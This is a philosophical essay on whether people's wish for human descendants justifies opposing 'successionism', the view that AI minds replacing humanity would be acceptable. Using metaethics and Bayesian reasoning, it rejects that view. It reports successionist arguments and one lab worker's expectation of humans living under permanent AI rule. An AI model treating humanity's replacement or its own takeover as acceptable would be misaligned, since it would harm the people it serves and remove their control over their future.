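# Wanting descendants and doing right: whether a personal preference for humanity's survival tells us what is good

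## The argument from wanting descendants

Many people want children and grandchildren, and many also want humanity to go on living long after everyone they know has died. Some writers on ethics take that second wish as a sign that humanity's survival is good, while others think it shows only what the people who have it are like. People who make the argument from wanting descendants accept the latter view but still oppose human extinction. They want to prevent it because they do not want it to happen, and they do not claim that morality supports them.

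The argument comes out of online debates over whether artificial minds should one day take humanity's place. Nina Panickssery, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, gives a stark version of the wish behind it. Suppose someone proved that human intelligence had a ceiling and that people had reached it. Her guess is that most of them would still not want their line of biological descendants to dwindle to zero while AI prospered. The full argument has five steps:

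1. I want my descendants to exist.
2. I have no reason to think that this preference tracks what is right.
3. So I have no reason to think that optimising the world for what is right would satisfy it.
4. Most people want something similar.
5. So we can cooperate to prevent humanity's end.

Someone could accept all five and still be undecided about whether extinction would be wrong. The more familiar arguments against extinction appeal to the happiness of future people, or to the wrong done to those who die.

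### Successionism

The argument's target is successionism, the view that humanity's replacement by better artificial minds would be acceptable or desirable. In September 2025, people drawn to this view met at the New York Academy of Sciences to discuss a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the organiser, an AI market researcher named Dan Faggella, asked the audience to suppose that consciousness is the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries it for now. If AI could carry it much further, and produce kinds of bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine, he saw no good reason to tie "all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, a movement for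 developing advanced AI as fast as possible, has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (training programs by reward), as calling succession to AI inevitable and advising people not to resist it, though the machines may "displace us from existence". The argument from wanting descendants cannot answer the claim of inevitability, because if nobody can stop the replacement, there is nothing to cooperate on. It can answer Faggella's claim, which is about value. The successor may be as good as he thinks, and I still do not want it to take my grandchildren's place.

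Successionists can find support in utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, whoever enjoys it. If artificial minds could enjoy far more well-being than people do, a world full of them would be better by this standard than a world full of humans. Opponents could reply that only biological creatures have moral value, but that claim is hard to defend. The argument from wanting descendants lets them object without relying on it.

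The argument also differs from other replies to successionism. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit calls such ideologies false and dangerous. One of the counter-arguments he lists is that people are still very far from the limits of their potential. He allows that some future humanity might choose to hand over, but thinks today's humanity should first become smarter and wiser. Panickssery thinks this concedes too much, because many successionists would happily agree that the handover lies in the future and that people should start preparing for it. She adds that a future humanity might want almost anything, and she would give that possibility no weight in present decisions unless it were particularly likely. Her deeper objection is that people often have reasons besides untapped potential for not wanting AI to succeed them, and she guesses that most would still object even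 if humanity had reached its full potential.

Philosophers would say that such people have a final preference, a preference for something for its own sake. An instrumental preference is for something as a means, as when a farmer wants sons to work the land, and it lapses once a tractor does the work better. Final preferences do not lapse in that way, but they can still change over time, since "final" means only that the thing is not wanted for the sake of anything further.

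### What kind of claim each step makes

The argument begins with a person reporting what they want. Many people could sincerely say the same, presumably largely because of evolution. The report can be false if the person has misjudged what they want, but it doesn't depend on a moral premise.

The second step belongs to metaethics, which asks what moral claims are about and how anyone could know them. It makes most sense if we assume moral realism, the view that some moral or evaluative truths hold regardless of anyone's attitudes, even those people would have after ideal reflection. If realism is true, my wanting something and its being right are separate facts, so anyone who treats the first as a guide to the second needs to explain how they are connected. Anti-realism, in the broad sense used here, is any view that denies attitude-independent truths of this kind. An anti-realist may still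 think moral judgements are true, for instance because what people value makes them true, and on such a view my preference might help determine what is right. Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox report, leans toward this view when she says that value is always value to someone, and that human beings are valuable to themselves.

The inference from the second step to the third is weaker than it looks. Write D for "the best possible world contains my descendants" and W for "I want descendants". If my preference does not track what is right, then learning W should not move my confidence in D:

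P(D | W) = P(D)

This doesn't determine how large P(D) is. If I already think, on other grounds, that D is 90 per cent likely, perhaps because any decent improvement of the world would begin with the people already in it, then I should still think so after noticing that I would like it to be true. The second step strictly implies only that *my wanting descendants* gives me no reason to expect them in the best world. The third step, as stated, also requires that nothing else gives me such a reason, which is a substantive claim about ethics that the argument doesn't defend.

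The phrase "optimising the world for what is right" also conflates "good", which describes outcomes, with "right", which describes actions. Utilitarians define the right act as the one with the best outcome. Many other moral theories don't, and on those it could be wrong to sterilise a population painlessly to make room for happier beings, even if the resulting world were better. Someone who holds such a theory can worry that the best world lacks her descendants and still be fairly sure that it would be wrong to bring that world about at her family's expense.

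The claim that most people want something similar is empirical, and surveys could bear on it. Panickssery presents her version as a guess. Kulveit asserts that most humans want their children to inherit the future, but gives no figures. He uses the claim to make a moral argument that succession would be illegitimate. If most people refuse it, it could come about mainly through force or trickery, and neither would make it right. In the argument from wanting descendants, the claim supports only a prediction that a person who wants humanity to continue will find allies. If the majority turned out to be small, Kulveit's charge of illegitimacy would lose some of its force, whereas the person who simply wants descendants would have fewer allies but the same motive.

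The word "similar" also needs care. Ana wants her descendants to exist and Ben wants his. Their wishes have the same form but different objects, and would conflict if a lifeboat had one seat left for a child. An agent-relative reason refers back to the person who has it, such as "because she is my daughter". An agent-neutral reason is one that everyone has equally, such as "because it would reduce suffering". Ana's reason to favour her daughter is agent-relative, so it gives Ben no reason to favour her. But both wishes depend on a wider human population, because neither line is likely to last without one. Ana and Ben can therefore both want humanity to survive, each for the sake of their own line, and some people also want it for its own sake.

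The conclusion is practical and does not need every step of the argument. The first and fourth steps, about what I want and what most people want, are enough to start a joint project. Householders along a river can likewise build a flood wall together when each cares only about a dry kitchen, without agreeing on whether floods are evil. The two steps about rightness explain why someone might bother with the project instead of trusting that a morally excellent future will take care of everyone's grandchildren.

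Unlike a successful moral argument, the argument from wanting descendants cannot show someone who accepts human extinction that he is mistaken. One guest at the New York symposium, a researcher at a major AI company, told Vox that it would be fine if humans did not survive, since AIs have learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. The argument can show only that he wants something else, and that other people have reason to stop him from getting it.

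### Would a well-aligned AI leave anything to fear?

The second and third steps answered an objection. AI developers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals it ought to. If they succeeded completely, a very powerful AI would do only what is right. It would then replace humanity only if that were right, which seems unlikely. So an opponent of successionism should work on alignment and stop worrying about replacement as such.

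The reply is that this reassures only people whose wishes coincide with what is right. A tenant who wants to keep her flat is not much comforted to hear that the court will reach the correct verdict, because that verdict may favour the landlord. Similarly, even if the future is guaranteed to be morally optimal, it may not include my descendants.

How strong this reply is depends on what the AI is aligned with. If the standard is a moral truth that holds whatever people think, the reply works. If the standard is what human beings want, and most of them want humanity to continue, an AI that replaced humanity would have failed, and the worry applies only where my wishes are unusual. For example, some proposals would have an AI follow idealised preferences, meaning what people would want with full information and after careful reflection. Reflection might persuade most people that it is cruel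 to have a child without genetic enhancement, when an enhanced child could expect a much better life. A perfectly aligned AI would then work against a couple who wanted an unenhanced child.

A sceptic about moral realism will find this exchange confused, because speaking of "the right thing to do" as if it were independent of everyone's preferences assumes realism without arguing for it. If I reject replacement under every circumstance I can foresee, the sceptic says, then I have made my judgement, and there is no further fact to consult. I think a defender's best response is to admit that the moral language was loose and restate the second step as a conditional: if there is a single scale of value that everyone ought to maximise, then special concern for beings who happen to resemble me would be hard to justify on that scale.

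If there is no such scale, there is no moral optimum, so we needn't worry about what it would contain. I would still want what I want, most people would still want what they want, and we could still do the same things together.

### Four things a person may want

"My descendants" can mean several things, and the argument changes with the meaning. Someone may want her own line to continue through children, grandchildren and whoever comes after them. She may want her family, the particular people she loves, to live and do well, whether or not they have children. She may want the human species to go on existing, whoever its members descend from. Or she may want some worthy successor, human or not, to inherit the future. An outcome that satisfies one of these wishes usually satisfies the others, but we can imagine a few that satisfy only some of them.

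| Outcome | My line | My family | The human species | Any worthy successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My children live happily and have no children; humanity thrives | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A disaster kills all my relatives; other people rebuild | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone now alive has a good, full life, nobody has more children, and admirable AIs inherit the Earth | No | Yes | No | Yes |
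| Over many generations my descendants alter themselves until nobody would call them human | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, if they are worthy |

The third row matters most for successionism. A person who cares only about the people she already loves has no reason to object to a gentle extinction of this kind, so love of family alone does not support the conclusion that we should prevent humanity's end. That conclusion requires a wish for a continuing line or for the survival of the species.

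Opponents of replacement often disagree about the last row. Someone can reject a sudden handover to machines but accept slow change, provided that each generation comes from the one before and endorses the next. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the word "successionism" hides this distinction. According to Torres, many technologists who reject replacement by AI still want posthumans to supplant the present biological species, as long as the posthumans are transformed humans, such as people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. Such a technologist may well want his own line to continue and may not care much whether the species does.

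In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Robin Hanson broadens the first wish to include the fourth. He takes "descendant" as a technical term from the general theory of Darwinian selection, for any later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it, and that tends to cause similar things itself. Likeness can pass through culture as well as DNA, so a novel counts as a descendant of its author. Even a pebble knocked along by another pebble counts, though its lineage soon ends. Hanson considers the descendants most worth indulging to be those that inherit the most features, most need support, do the least harm to other descendants and have the best prospects of spreading. He thinks advanced AIs, which absorb nearly all the human culture they can, are likely to qualify.

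One reader answered that people rarely give moral weight to descendants as such, and care instead about particular human beings and about humanity in general. That seems right about most people. Hanson's definition may be good biology, but a woman who wants grandchildren would not be satisfied to learn that her novel counts as a descendant. Still, he could say "I want my descendants to exist" and welcome the future that the argument's defenders hope to prevent, so they have to say which descendants they mean before they count him as an ally.

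All four wishes concern who exists and leave open who is in charge. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory. He expected people to survive under the permanent rule of a superintelligent and, he hoped, benevolent AI. He told her he would prefer a different outcome but thought this one much better than everyone dying. Someone who wanted only for her family line to continue would have no objection to that future, but she would object strongly if she also wanted her great-grandchildren to run their own affairs.

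## Whether a desire is evidence that its object is good

The second step of the argument was that I have no reason to think that my wish for descendants tracks what is right. This seems a modest claim, since we don't usually treat people's desire for cigarettes or revenge as a sign that these things are good. But some philosophers think that wanting something is evidence that it is good, much as a rose's looking red is evidence that it is red. If they are right, the second step is false as it stands.

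### Desires as appearances of value

*The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) collects rival accounts of what a desire is. In one of them, the philosopher Graham Oddie argues that to desire something is for it to appear good in some way, and to be averse to something is for it to appear bad. Something can appear good without being good, and without seeming good on reflection. A white rose looks pink through tinted glasses even to someone who knows it is white. In the same way, the next cigarette can appear good to a smoker who firmly believes it would be bad for him.

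An appearance supports a belief without guaranteeing it. If a rose looks red to me, I have some reason to believe that it is red, but I lose that reason if I notice a red lamp above it. Philosophers call this kind of support defeasible. Oddie thinks that desires give defeasible support to beliefs about value, and that we need some source of such support. Formal principles (for example, that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C) are consistent with nothing being better than anything else. To reach a claim such as "pleasure is better than pain", we need data, and desires provide plenty.

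Oddie also argues from two imaginary cases. A demon has wired a man's brain so that he turns on every radio within reach. The man doesn't enjoy it, sees no point in it and cannot stop. Oddie thinks he has a tic and no desire, and that the tic gives him no reason to turn radios on. A woman behaves in the same way, but a radio's being on seems good to her, and she feels satisfied when she hears it. She does want radios to be on, and given how things seem to her, it makes sense for her to turn them on. According to Oddie, the difference is that a radio's being on appears valuable to her but not to him.

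A realist can accept all this, and so can someone who thinks that every appearance of value is an illusion. *The Primacy of the Passions* rejects the comparison with perception and holds that value results when people reflect on their desires and put them in order. On that account, desires are part of what makes up value, so we shouldn't treat them as perceptions of value that already exists. Oddie's view is most useful to a realist, because it offers a connection the realist otherwise lacks between wanting something and its being good.

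Ana, the parent from the lifeboat example, wants her line to continue. On Oddie's view, something therefore appears good to her from her position as a mother. Oddie understands desire in its most basic sense as preferring that something be the case to its not being the case. So Ana's line continuing appears better to her than its ending, and what she is comparing depends on how she imagines that ending. If she pictures an empty planet, her preference has no bearing on a planet full of admirable AIs. Panickssery's guess about what most people want concerned the comparison with AIs, and someone could strongly prefer their line continuing to an empty planet but have a weak preference, or none, when the alternative is a planet of admirable AIs.

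Ana could lose whatever support the appearance gives her if she discovered that she was picturing happy grandchildren when hers would inherit a painful disease, or if she learned something about where her wish came from. Suppose the demon also gave the radio-loving woman her desire. Once she knows this, Oddie says, she is like someone looking at the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal, but she no longer has any reason to believe that they are. If natural selection gave Ana her wish, that might defeat the appearance in the same way, though showing this would take a separate argument.

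Even if Ana's wish does good, that doesn't restore its support for the claim that its object is good. Suppose a demon threatens to do something terrible unless you admire him. You should admire him if you can, but he is still contemptible, so your admiration would misrepresent him. Oddie uses the case to distinguish whether an attitude is good to have from whether it is accurate. Similarly, if people who want a long line of descendants look after their children better and pollute less, we should be glad that they want it, but those benefits don't tell us whether it would be good for the line to continue.

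### When a preference counts as evidence

The analogy with vision doesn't tell us how much support a desire gives, or whether a particular desire gives any. For that we need a condition that applies to evidence of every kind. Let G be "it is good that my descendants exist" and W be "I want my descendants to exist". Then W supports G only if I would be likelier to have the preference if G were true than if it were false:

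P(W | G) > P(W | not-G)

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect:

P(G | W) = P(W | G) P(G) / [P(W | G) P(G) + P(W | not-G) P(not-G)]

Suppose I begin undecided about G, the claim that the existence of descendants would be good, so P(G) = 0.5. Suppose also that I would have a 0.95 chance of wanting descendants if G were true. If the chance would be 0.5 if G were false, then noticing that I want descendants should raise my confidence in G to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.25), or about 0.66. If the chance would be 0.95 either way, my confidence should stay at 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.475) = 0.5. In that second case, how strongly I want descendants makes no difference, unless the strength of my desire depends on whether G is true.

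Neither the formula nor the comparison with perception establishes the two likelihoods. Oddie reports that Dennis Stampe, who proposed a similar theory in the 1980s, thought that desires must be at least fairly reliable indicators of goodness to count as perceptions. So anyone who calls Ana's wish a perception of value is already assuming that she would be less likely to have it if her descendants' existence weren't good. Oddie's more cautious claim is that an appearance is evidence until something defeats it. Much of the disagreement about the second step is over which side must first give a reason. Someone who accepts Oddie's claim will start with unequal likelihoods and keep them until there is a reason to equalise them, whereas a sceptic will want a reason to think them unequal in the first place.

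Many philosophers think the basic moral truths are necessary. If it is good for human lives to continue, then perhaps it is good in every possible world. In that case P(W | not-G) has to express my uncertainty. It can't measure how often I would want descendants across the possible worlds where G is false, because there aren't any.

Imagine someone who wonders whether 7,919 is prime and types it into a program. The number could not have been anything other than what it is, but she doesn't know which it is. If she thinks the program is less likely to print "prime" for numbers that aren't, then seeing the word is evidence for her. If she discovers that it prints "prime" whatever she types, she has no evidence left. That discovery corresponds to the example in which I would have a 0.95 chance of wanting descendants either way. (Some of what G depends on is contingent in any case, such as whether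 my descendants would be happy.)

Most people will be unsure which kind of program they are running. Suppose Ana thinks there is a one in five chance that wishes like hers respond to value, in which case she would have a 0.05 chance of wanting descendants if their existence weren't good. Otherwise, she would have a 0.95 chance of wanting them whether or not their existence was good. Then P(W | not-G) is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.77, and her confidence in G should rise slightly, from 0.5 to about 0.55. Someone who says that her preference gives her *no* reason to think its object good has to be certain that there is no such link, or think that some other consideration exactly offsets it. The defensible version of the second step is that her preference gives her little reason, and how little depends on her view of where such preferences come from.

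Most people want the same thing Ana wants, but how much this strengthens her case depends on whether their wishes are independent. If ten people's wishes were independent, and each were 1.9 times as likely to occur if its object were good as if it were not (the ratio of 0.95 to 0.5), together they would raise even odds to more than 600 to 1. But human beings share an ancestry and much of their upbringing. If one cause gave all ten people the wish, the last nine wishes add almost nothing to the first.

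Even strong support for G would leave a gap in the argument against the second step. Ana would have reason to think it good that her descendants exist, but the best possible world might still lack many good things.

### Two parents and one seat

Ana wants the last seat in the lifeboat for her daughter, and Ben wants it for his son. If a preference is an appearance that one thing is better than another, then saving her daughter appears better to Ana, and saving his son appears better to Ben. They can't both be right. If Ana treats her preference as evidence, she ought to treat Ben's as evidence too, and the two cancel out. *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* raises the general puzzle of why two people looking at values that are already there don't see the same ones.

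Oddie (2014), in *Thinking Globally, Acting Locally*, considers several solutions. One, borrowed from Wlodek Rabinowicz, allows that more than one ranking of the same options may be permissible. Two things can be roughly matched in value without being exactly equal, so that slightly improving one doesn't settle which is better. Perhaps the two children are like this, and both parents' preferences are permissible. It would be odd to think that Ana's daughter had earned the seat by learning a little more piano. But the approach still requires both parents to be indifferent and toss a coin if the children's rescues are exactly equal in value, and to prefer the better rescue if they are not. Oddie finds these demands too strict.

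Oddie's more ambitious reply appeals to perspective. If I stand beside one of two boxes of the same size, it takes up more of my view than the other. Someone standing beside the other box sees the reverse, and neither of us is misperceiving. Oddie suggests that we can also be nearer to or farther from things of value, and that nearer goods should loom larger in our desires. Suppose your daughter and a stranger are in equally terrible pain and there is one dose of morphine. He thinks it is fitting for you to prefer that your daughter gets it, but that you should not conclude that her pain is worse.

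Oddie's last remark implies that Ana's desire supports the belief that descendants matter, but not that hers matter more than other people's. When a nearby box fills more of my view, I don't infer that it is larger than the others. I allow for the distance and conclude only that there is a box there of some size. If Ana allows in the same way for how close she is to her own line, she is left with the belief that its continuing is good, and Ben can reach the same belief about his. Ana may still be morally permitted to save her daughter first, but that would need a different defence.

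The same correction applies when the choice is between humanity and its successors. Faggella could say that human beings weigh heavily in our preferences because we are close to them, while the minds he hopes for are far away. If Oddie is right about perspective, we would expect people to prefer humanity's survival even if the successors were equally good, or somewhat better. On his account, then, Ana's preference is not a mistake, but it is poor evidence that humanity's survival would be better than replacement. It may still be evidence that the end of humanity would be the loss of something good, but many successionists could accept that.

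I can make the correction for the boxes by walking round them or using a tape measure. Ana could ask people who don't share her position, such as childless strangers, whether the continuation of her line seems good to them too, and their agreement would be some check on how it looks to her. This is harder for humanity as a whole, because everyone she could ask is human. Oddie concedes that talk of distance in value space is somewhat metaphorical, and the metaphor is least helpful in this case, where we would most like a measurement.

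He has a further reply that doesn't use the metaphor. Perhaps people fundamentally want properties, or ways they themselves could be, and these are also what has value. Two skiers who both want to win the gold medal want the same thing, though only one can have it. Similarly, Ana and Ben each want to have a surviving child and living descendants, and both can be right that this is a good condition to be in.

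Oddie applies the idea to a case in which an asteroid will destroy one of two inhabited planets. Yours is very slightly less valuable. He thinks it is still fitting for you to prefer that yours survives, because being reduced to rubble along with everyone you love would be a very bad condition to end up in. It is also fitting for the people on the other planet to prefer that theirs survives.

The reply depends on Oddie's view that value is proportional to richness, roughly the degree to which something is both complex and unified. Few philosophers have held this view. The reply also works only if the difference in value is not too large. In the asteroid case, saving your own planet loses very little value overall. But Oddie allows that a distant ecosystem could be so much richer than a conservationist's local wetlands that her love for them would no longer make it fitting to prefer saving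 them. Some successionists expect artificial minds to produce bliss beyond human imagining. If the difference is that large, this defence of Ana's preference probably fails.

### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Gregory (2017), in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, proposes a rival to Oddie's theory, on which desiring to do something is the same thing as believing that you have a normative reason to do it. A normative reason is anything that counts in favour of the action. If I have lost my scarf and want to buy another, my desire to buy one is my belief that I have a reason to. The view is attractive partly because it explains why desires respond to evidence about reasons. If someone asks whether you want a spare ticket to China, for example, you think about the sights, the food and the weather.

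On this view, Ana's desire to raise children is her belief that she has a reason to. That belief may be true, but she can't cite it as evidence for itself. She has to assess her grounds for it, such as her pleasure in her own family or her hope that someone will go on speaking her grandmother's language. Someone else might treat her belief as a kind of testimony, but for Ana the desire adds nothing to the grounds she already had. Because desires as Gregory describes them need support from elsewhere, they don't give beliefs about value the starting point that Oddie's appearances were meant to provide.

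The lifeboat is less of a puzzle for Gregory. Ana can believe that she has a reason to save her daughter while Ben believes that he has a reason to save his son, and both beliefs can be true if the reasons are agent-relative. Ana can also want descendants while doubting that morality favours them, because Gregory doesn't require the reasons to be moral ones. She would contradict herself only if she said that nothing counted in favour of having them.

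Many people would describe the longing for a baby as something that comes over them, which doesn't sound much like a belief. Discussing a similar objection about hunger, Gregory separates the feeling of hunger from the desire to eat, since someone on a religious fast can have the feeling without the desire. By the same reasoning, the longing would be a feeling that people often treat as a reason to have children, and the desire would be their belief that they have that reason. His account is harder to apply to a wish about people who will live centuries from now. He analyses only desires to act, and assumes he could extend the account by treating other desires as desires to bring something about. But Ana can want her line to last a thousand years while seeing almost nothing she could do to bring that about.

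### Wanting what we see no good in

Oddie and Gregory both connect desire with something favourable in its object, but other philosophers think the connection often fails. Chappell (2007), reviewing Oddie's earlier book *Value, Reality and Desire*, offers Milton's Satan as a counterexample, since he seems to desire evil as evil. Oddie answers that Satan may well want a thing he judges to be evil, so long as it doesn't also strike him as evil. Chappell finds this awkward and suggests that Oddie retreat to the claim that desiring something is typically experiencing it as good. If we accept this weaker claim, we would have to show that Ana's wish is typical before counting it as an appearance of value.

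Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, in Lauria and Deonna's collection, give more ordinary examples. During a business meeting, you remember a joke that is offensive and unfunny. You see nothing good about telling it, but you want to tell it anyway. In another example, a film lover wants to see a new film that has divided the critics. She will think the evening wasted if the film is bad, and she has no idea whether it will be, so seeing it appears neither good nor bad to her. Oddie could insist that telling the joke and seeing the film must appear good in some respect, if only as a release or a way to satisfy curiosity. But he would then need evidence that they do, apart from the desire itself, or his thesis would be true by stipulation.

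They also object that most of our desires are standing ones, which we have even while we aren't thinking about them. Ana wants descendants even while she is asleep and nothing appears to her. This is a serious problem for the claim that every desire *is* an appearance, but less serious for the claim about evidence. Ana sometimes lies awake thinking about her grandchildren, and their existence may well appear good to her then. Those occasions would give her evidence that it is good. Someone who wants descendants just as steadily, but to whom their existence never appears good, would have no such evidence.

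Döring and Eker think of a standing desire as a complex set of dispositions, including dispositions to act, form long-term intentions and make plans. A couple might show that they want descendants by moving to a bigger flat and saving for school fees, whatever they think about value. This account fits the argument from wanting descendants, which depends on people acting on their wish but not on their believing that the wish shows them what is good.

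It doesn't prove the second step, though. The mercury in a thermometer doesn't feel warmth, yet its height is evidence of the temperature because heat makes it rise. Likewise, a disposition to protect one's descendants could be evidence that their existence is good, if people were more likely to have the disposition when their descendants' existence was good than when it wasn't. To find out whether they are, we have to ask what causes the disposition.

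## What the evolutionary origin of the preference implies

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Panickssery describes a preference for her own kind as "hardwired in me from biology", and says she would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. Many parents would say much the same. But if evolution gave people this preference because it helped their ancestors leave offspring, they might have it whether or not what they prefer is good.

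A debunking argument is an attempt to show that a belief or attitude loses support because its causes had nothing to do with its truth. Suppose Ana discovers that she distrusts her new neighbour only because he looks like the villain in a film she saw as a child. She has lost her reason for thinking him dishonest, but she hasn't learned that he is honest. Similarly, an evolutionary explanation of her wish for descendants could show, at most, that the wish is no evidence that their existence would be good. It couldn't show that their existence would be bad.

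### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Sharon Street (2006) makes an argument of this kind against realists in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. The argument concerns all our evaluative attitudes, including desires, so it covers both Ana's wish and any belief she has about what she wishes for.

Street's premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. A creature that treated kinship as a reason to help would leave more offspring than one that treated it as a reason to attack, which would kill its own young and whose tendencies would soon disappear. As evidence that something like this happened, Street lists six judgements that people have made across many periods and cultures, and pairs each with an opposite that hardly anyone accepts.

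| Familiar judgement | Opposite |
|---|---|
| If something would help me survive, that is a reason to do it | It is a reason not to do it |
| If something would benefit a relative, that is a reason to do it | It is a reason not to do it |
| We owe more to our own children than to strangers | We owe more to strangers than to our own children |
| If someone treats me well, I have a reason to treat them well in return | I have a reason to harm them in return |
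| Altruistic people deserve admiration and reward | They deserve dislike and punishment |
| If someone harms me deliberately, I have a reason to shun or punish them | I have a reason to seek them out and reward them |

Creatures that valued their own survival tended to survive. A tendency to help relatives could spread because relatives often share genes, and a tendency to return favours could spread because those who returned them kept receiving them. If people everywhere had made the opposite judgements, that would have been strong evidence against Street's premise. She also points out that chimpanzees seem to feel drawn to help their offspring and others who have groomed them or shared food.

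Street thinks natural selection shaped our moral judgements indirectly. It acted on simpler tendencies, such as the pull a bird may feel to feed its chicks, and these later influenced the judgements people made in words. If humans had evolved more like lions, males would often have felt that killing another male's young was called for. Street thinks our considered moral judgements would then have been very different too.

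Because the influence is indirect, "hardwired" may be too strong a word for some of these wishes. None of the six judgements is about people who will live in a thousand years, and a bird that feeds its chicks has no view about their remote descendants. Love for one's living children is the most likely to be a product of selection. The wish for a continuing line presumably develops when people who love their children learn to think about centuries, perhaps with some help from surnames, inheritance and religion. The wish for the species to survive is further removed from selection, since a tendency to help relatives is not a tendency to help humanity. Street herself warns against assuming that every trait is an adaptation. Still, a partly cultural origin would make these wishes more reliable only if the culture was responding to what is good.

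Street then asks how the pressures of selection are related to the evaluative truths in which realists believe. If they are unrelated, letting selection shape our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. Since there are a huge number of possible evaluative judgements, most of those we make would probably be wrong. She thinks this result is too far-fetched for a realist to accept.

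A realist could answer that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but she says we can assess some of our values only by relying on others. If selection distorted all the values people started with, it also distorted the ones they use to check the rest. When Ana asks herself whether it would be good for her line to continue, she may think of how much she loves her daughter, or how sad it would be if nobody remembered her grandmother. Those thoughts probably have much the same origin as the wish she is trying to test.

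The other possibility is that selection and evaluative truth are related. A realist would naturally propose that selection favoured people who could recognise evaluative truths, just as it favoured giraffes with long necks (a comparison Street takes from Derek Parfit). On this "tracking account", Ana's ancestors came to value their children because children are valuable and it was useful to notice this. Street prefers what she calls the "adaptive link account", on which valuing one's children links a situation to a useful response, somewhat like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who saw a child's hunger as a reason to feed it had more surviving children, and they would have had just as many even if the hunger had not really been a reason.

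Street thinks the adaptive link account is the much better scientific explanation. It is simpler, because it doesn't mention independent evaluative truths. It is also clearer, because a predator may eat an animal that fails to notice it, but it is hard to see what would happen to an animal that failed to notice an independent truth about value. And the account explains attitudes that many of us now reject. People tend to judge that someone's being an outsider is a reason to treat him worse. This makes sense if the tendency once directed help towards relatives and likely allies, but someone who thinks the judgement is false can't explain it as the perception of a truth.

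She concludes that we should give up realism for a view on which evaluative truths depend on our attitudes. Someone who makes the argument from wanting descendants can use her reasoning without accepting that conclusion. He can say that if there are independent truths about value, the adaptive link account is probably the right explanation of his wish. He would then have been just as likely to want descendants if their existence weren't good, so his wanting them is no evidence that it is.

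### Enoch's third-factor explanation

Street claims that realists who accept any relation between selection and evaluative truth must say that selection tracked the truth. David Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, offers them another option. His task is difficult because he defends a kind of realism on which evaluative truths neither depend on our attitudes nor cause anything.

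Two things can match even though neither causes the other. Two strangers' phones show the same time because both take it from the network. Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation. In Enoch's version, which the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) sets out at length, the factor that connects our attitudes with the truth is survival:

1. Survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good.
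2. Natural selection favoured creatures whose attitudes helped them to survive and reproduce.
3. So natural selection gave people attitudes that tend to favour something good.
4. So those attitudes match the truth about value better than chance would predict, although the truth didn't cause them.

Two phones show the same time because the network sets both, but survival doesn't determine what is valuable in that way. Enoch simply assumes that survival is good. On that assumption, he can explain why our ancestors' preferences tended towards something good without supposing that they perceived value, because selection favoured whatever helped them survive.

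The assumption is modest. Philosophical Disquisitions explains that survival needn't be the highest good, and that the survival of some especially evil creatures could be bad. It is enough if survival is good for creatures like us, even if only because it makes other goods possible. Enoch also doesn't have to explain a perfect match. Realists don't think that people are always right about value, and people may have improved on a poor start by removing inconsistencies and drawing analogies. He adds that some facts may have no explanation. If realists couldn't explain the match, their theory would be less plausible, but it could still be more plausible than its rivals.

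An obvious objection is that Enoch has replaced one lucky coincidence with another, since selection just happened to favour something good. He doubts that selection could have favoured anything else. He also thinks it is better to accept one coincidence than a separate one for each of our values, and says that similar luck lies behind our mathematical abilities. The comparison with mathematics doesn't help him much. Philosophical Disquisitions observes that the physical world seems to have a mathematical structure, so it isn't surprising that creatures who deal with that world get some mathematics right. One of its readers adds that mathematical truths are tightly connected, so a few of them can lead us to many others. Knowing that reproduction is good tells us much less about the rest of ethics.

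### Assuming the point at issue

Enoch's assumption causes special trouble for the wish for descendants. If Ben wonders whether gratitude is a virtue, a follower of Enoch can tell him that people feel grateful because gratitude helped their ancestors to survive, that survival is good, and that gratitude therefore probably has some value. Ben may not be convinced, but at least the argument supports gratitude with a premise about something else, namely survival.

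Ana wants to know whether it is good that her descendants exist. Reproductive success consists in having descendants, so the assumption that reproductive success is at least somewhat good comes very close to answering her question. If the assumption is true, she can reach her conclusion without relying on her wish, and if it is false, Enoch's explanation gives her no reason to trust the wish. Either way, noticing that she wants descendants shouldn't make her more confident that their existence is good.

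She can't assume only that survival is good and leave out reproduction, because her wish is about new people. It could be good for her and her daughter to go on living without it being good for new people to come into existence.

The part of the assumption about reproduction has a further problem, because selection favors creatures that leave more descendants than their rivals. A male lion that kills another male's cubs and then mates with their mother may do well by this standard, but few people would call the result good. Enoch can allow for exceptions, because he only needs a rough match. But the exceptions are likely to come where one line gains at another's expense, as when Ana and Ben want the same seat in the lifeboat. At best, the assumption supports the belief that it is good for people to have descendants, which gives Ana no reason to think it better for her descendants to get the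 seat than Ben's.

Enoch's view does little against successionism either. On that view, survival may be good because it is connected with more basic goods, such as the absence of pain. Faggella could agree and add that artificial minds would have more of those goods than we do. Survival is usually better than death or infertility, but it doesn't follow that humanity's survival would be better than a world full of happy machines.

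Other critics of Enoch object to assuming that survival is good, even where that assumption is further from the conclusion. According to Klenk's *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* (2017), they argue that a debunking argument casts doubt on moral beliefs in general, including the belief that survival is good, so we can't use that belief to restore our confidence in the others.

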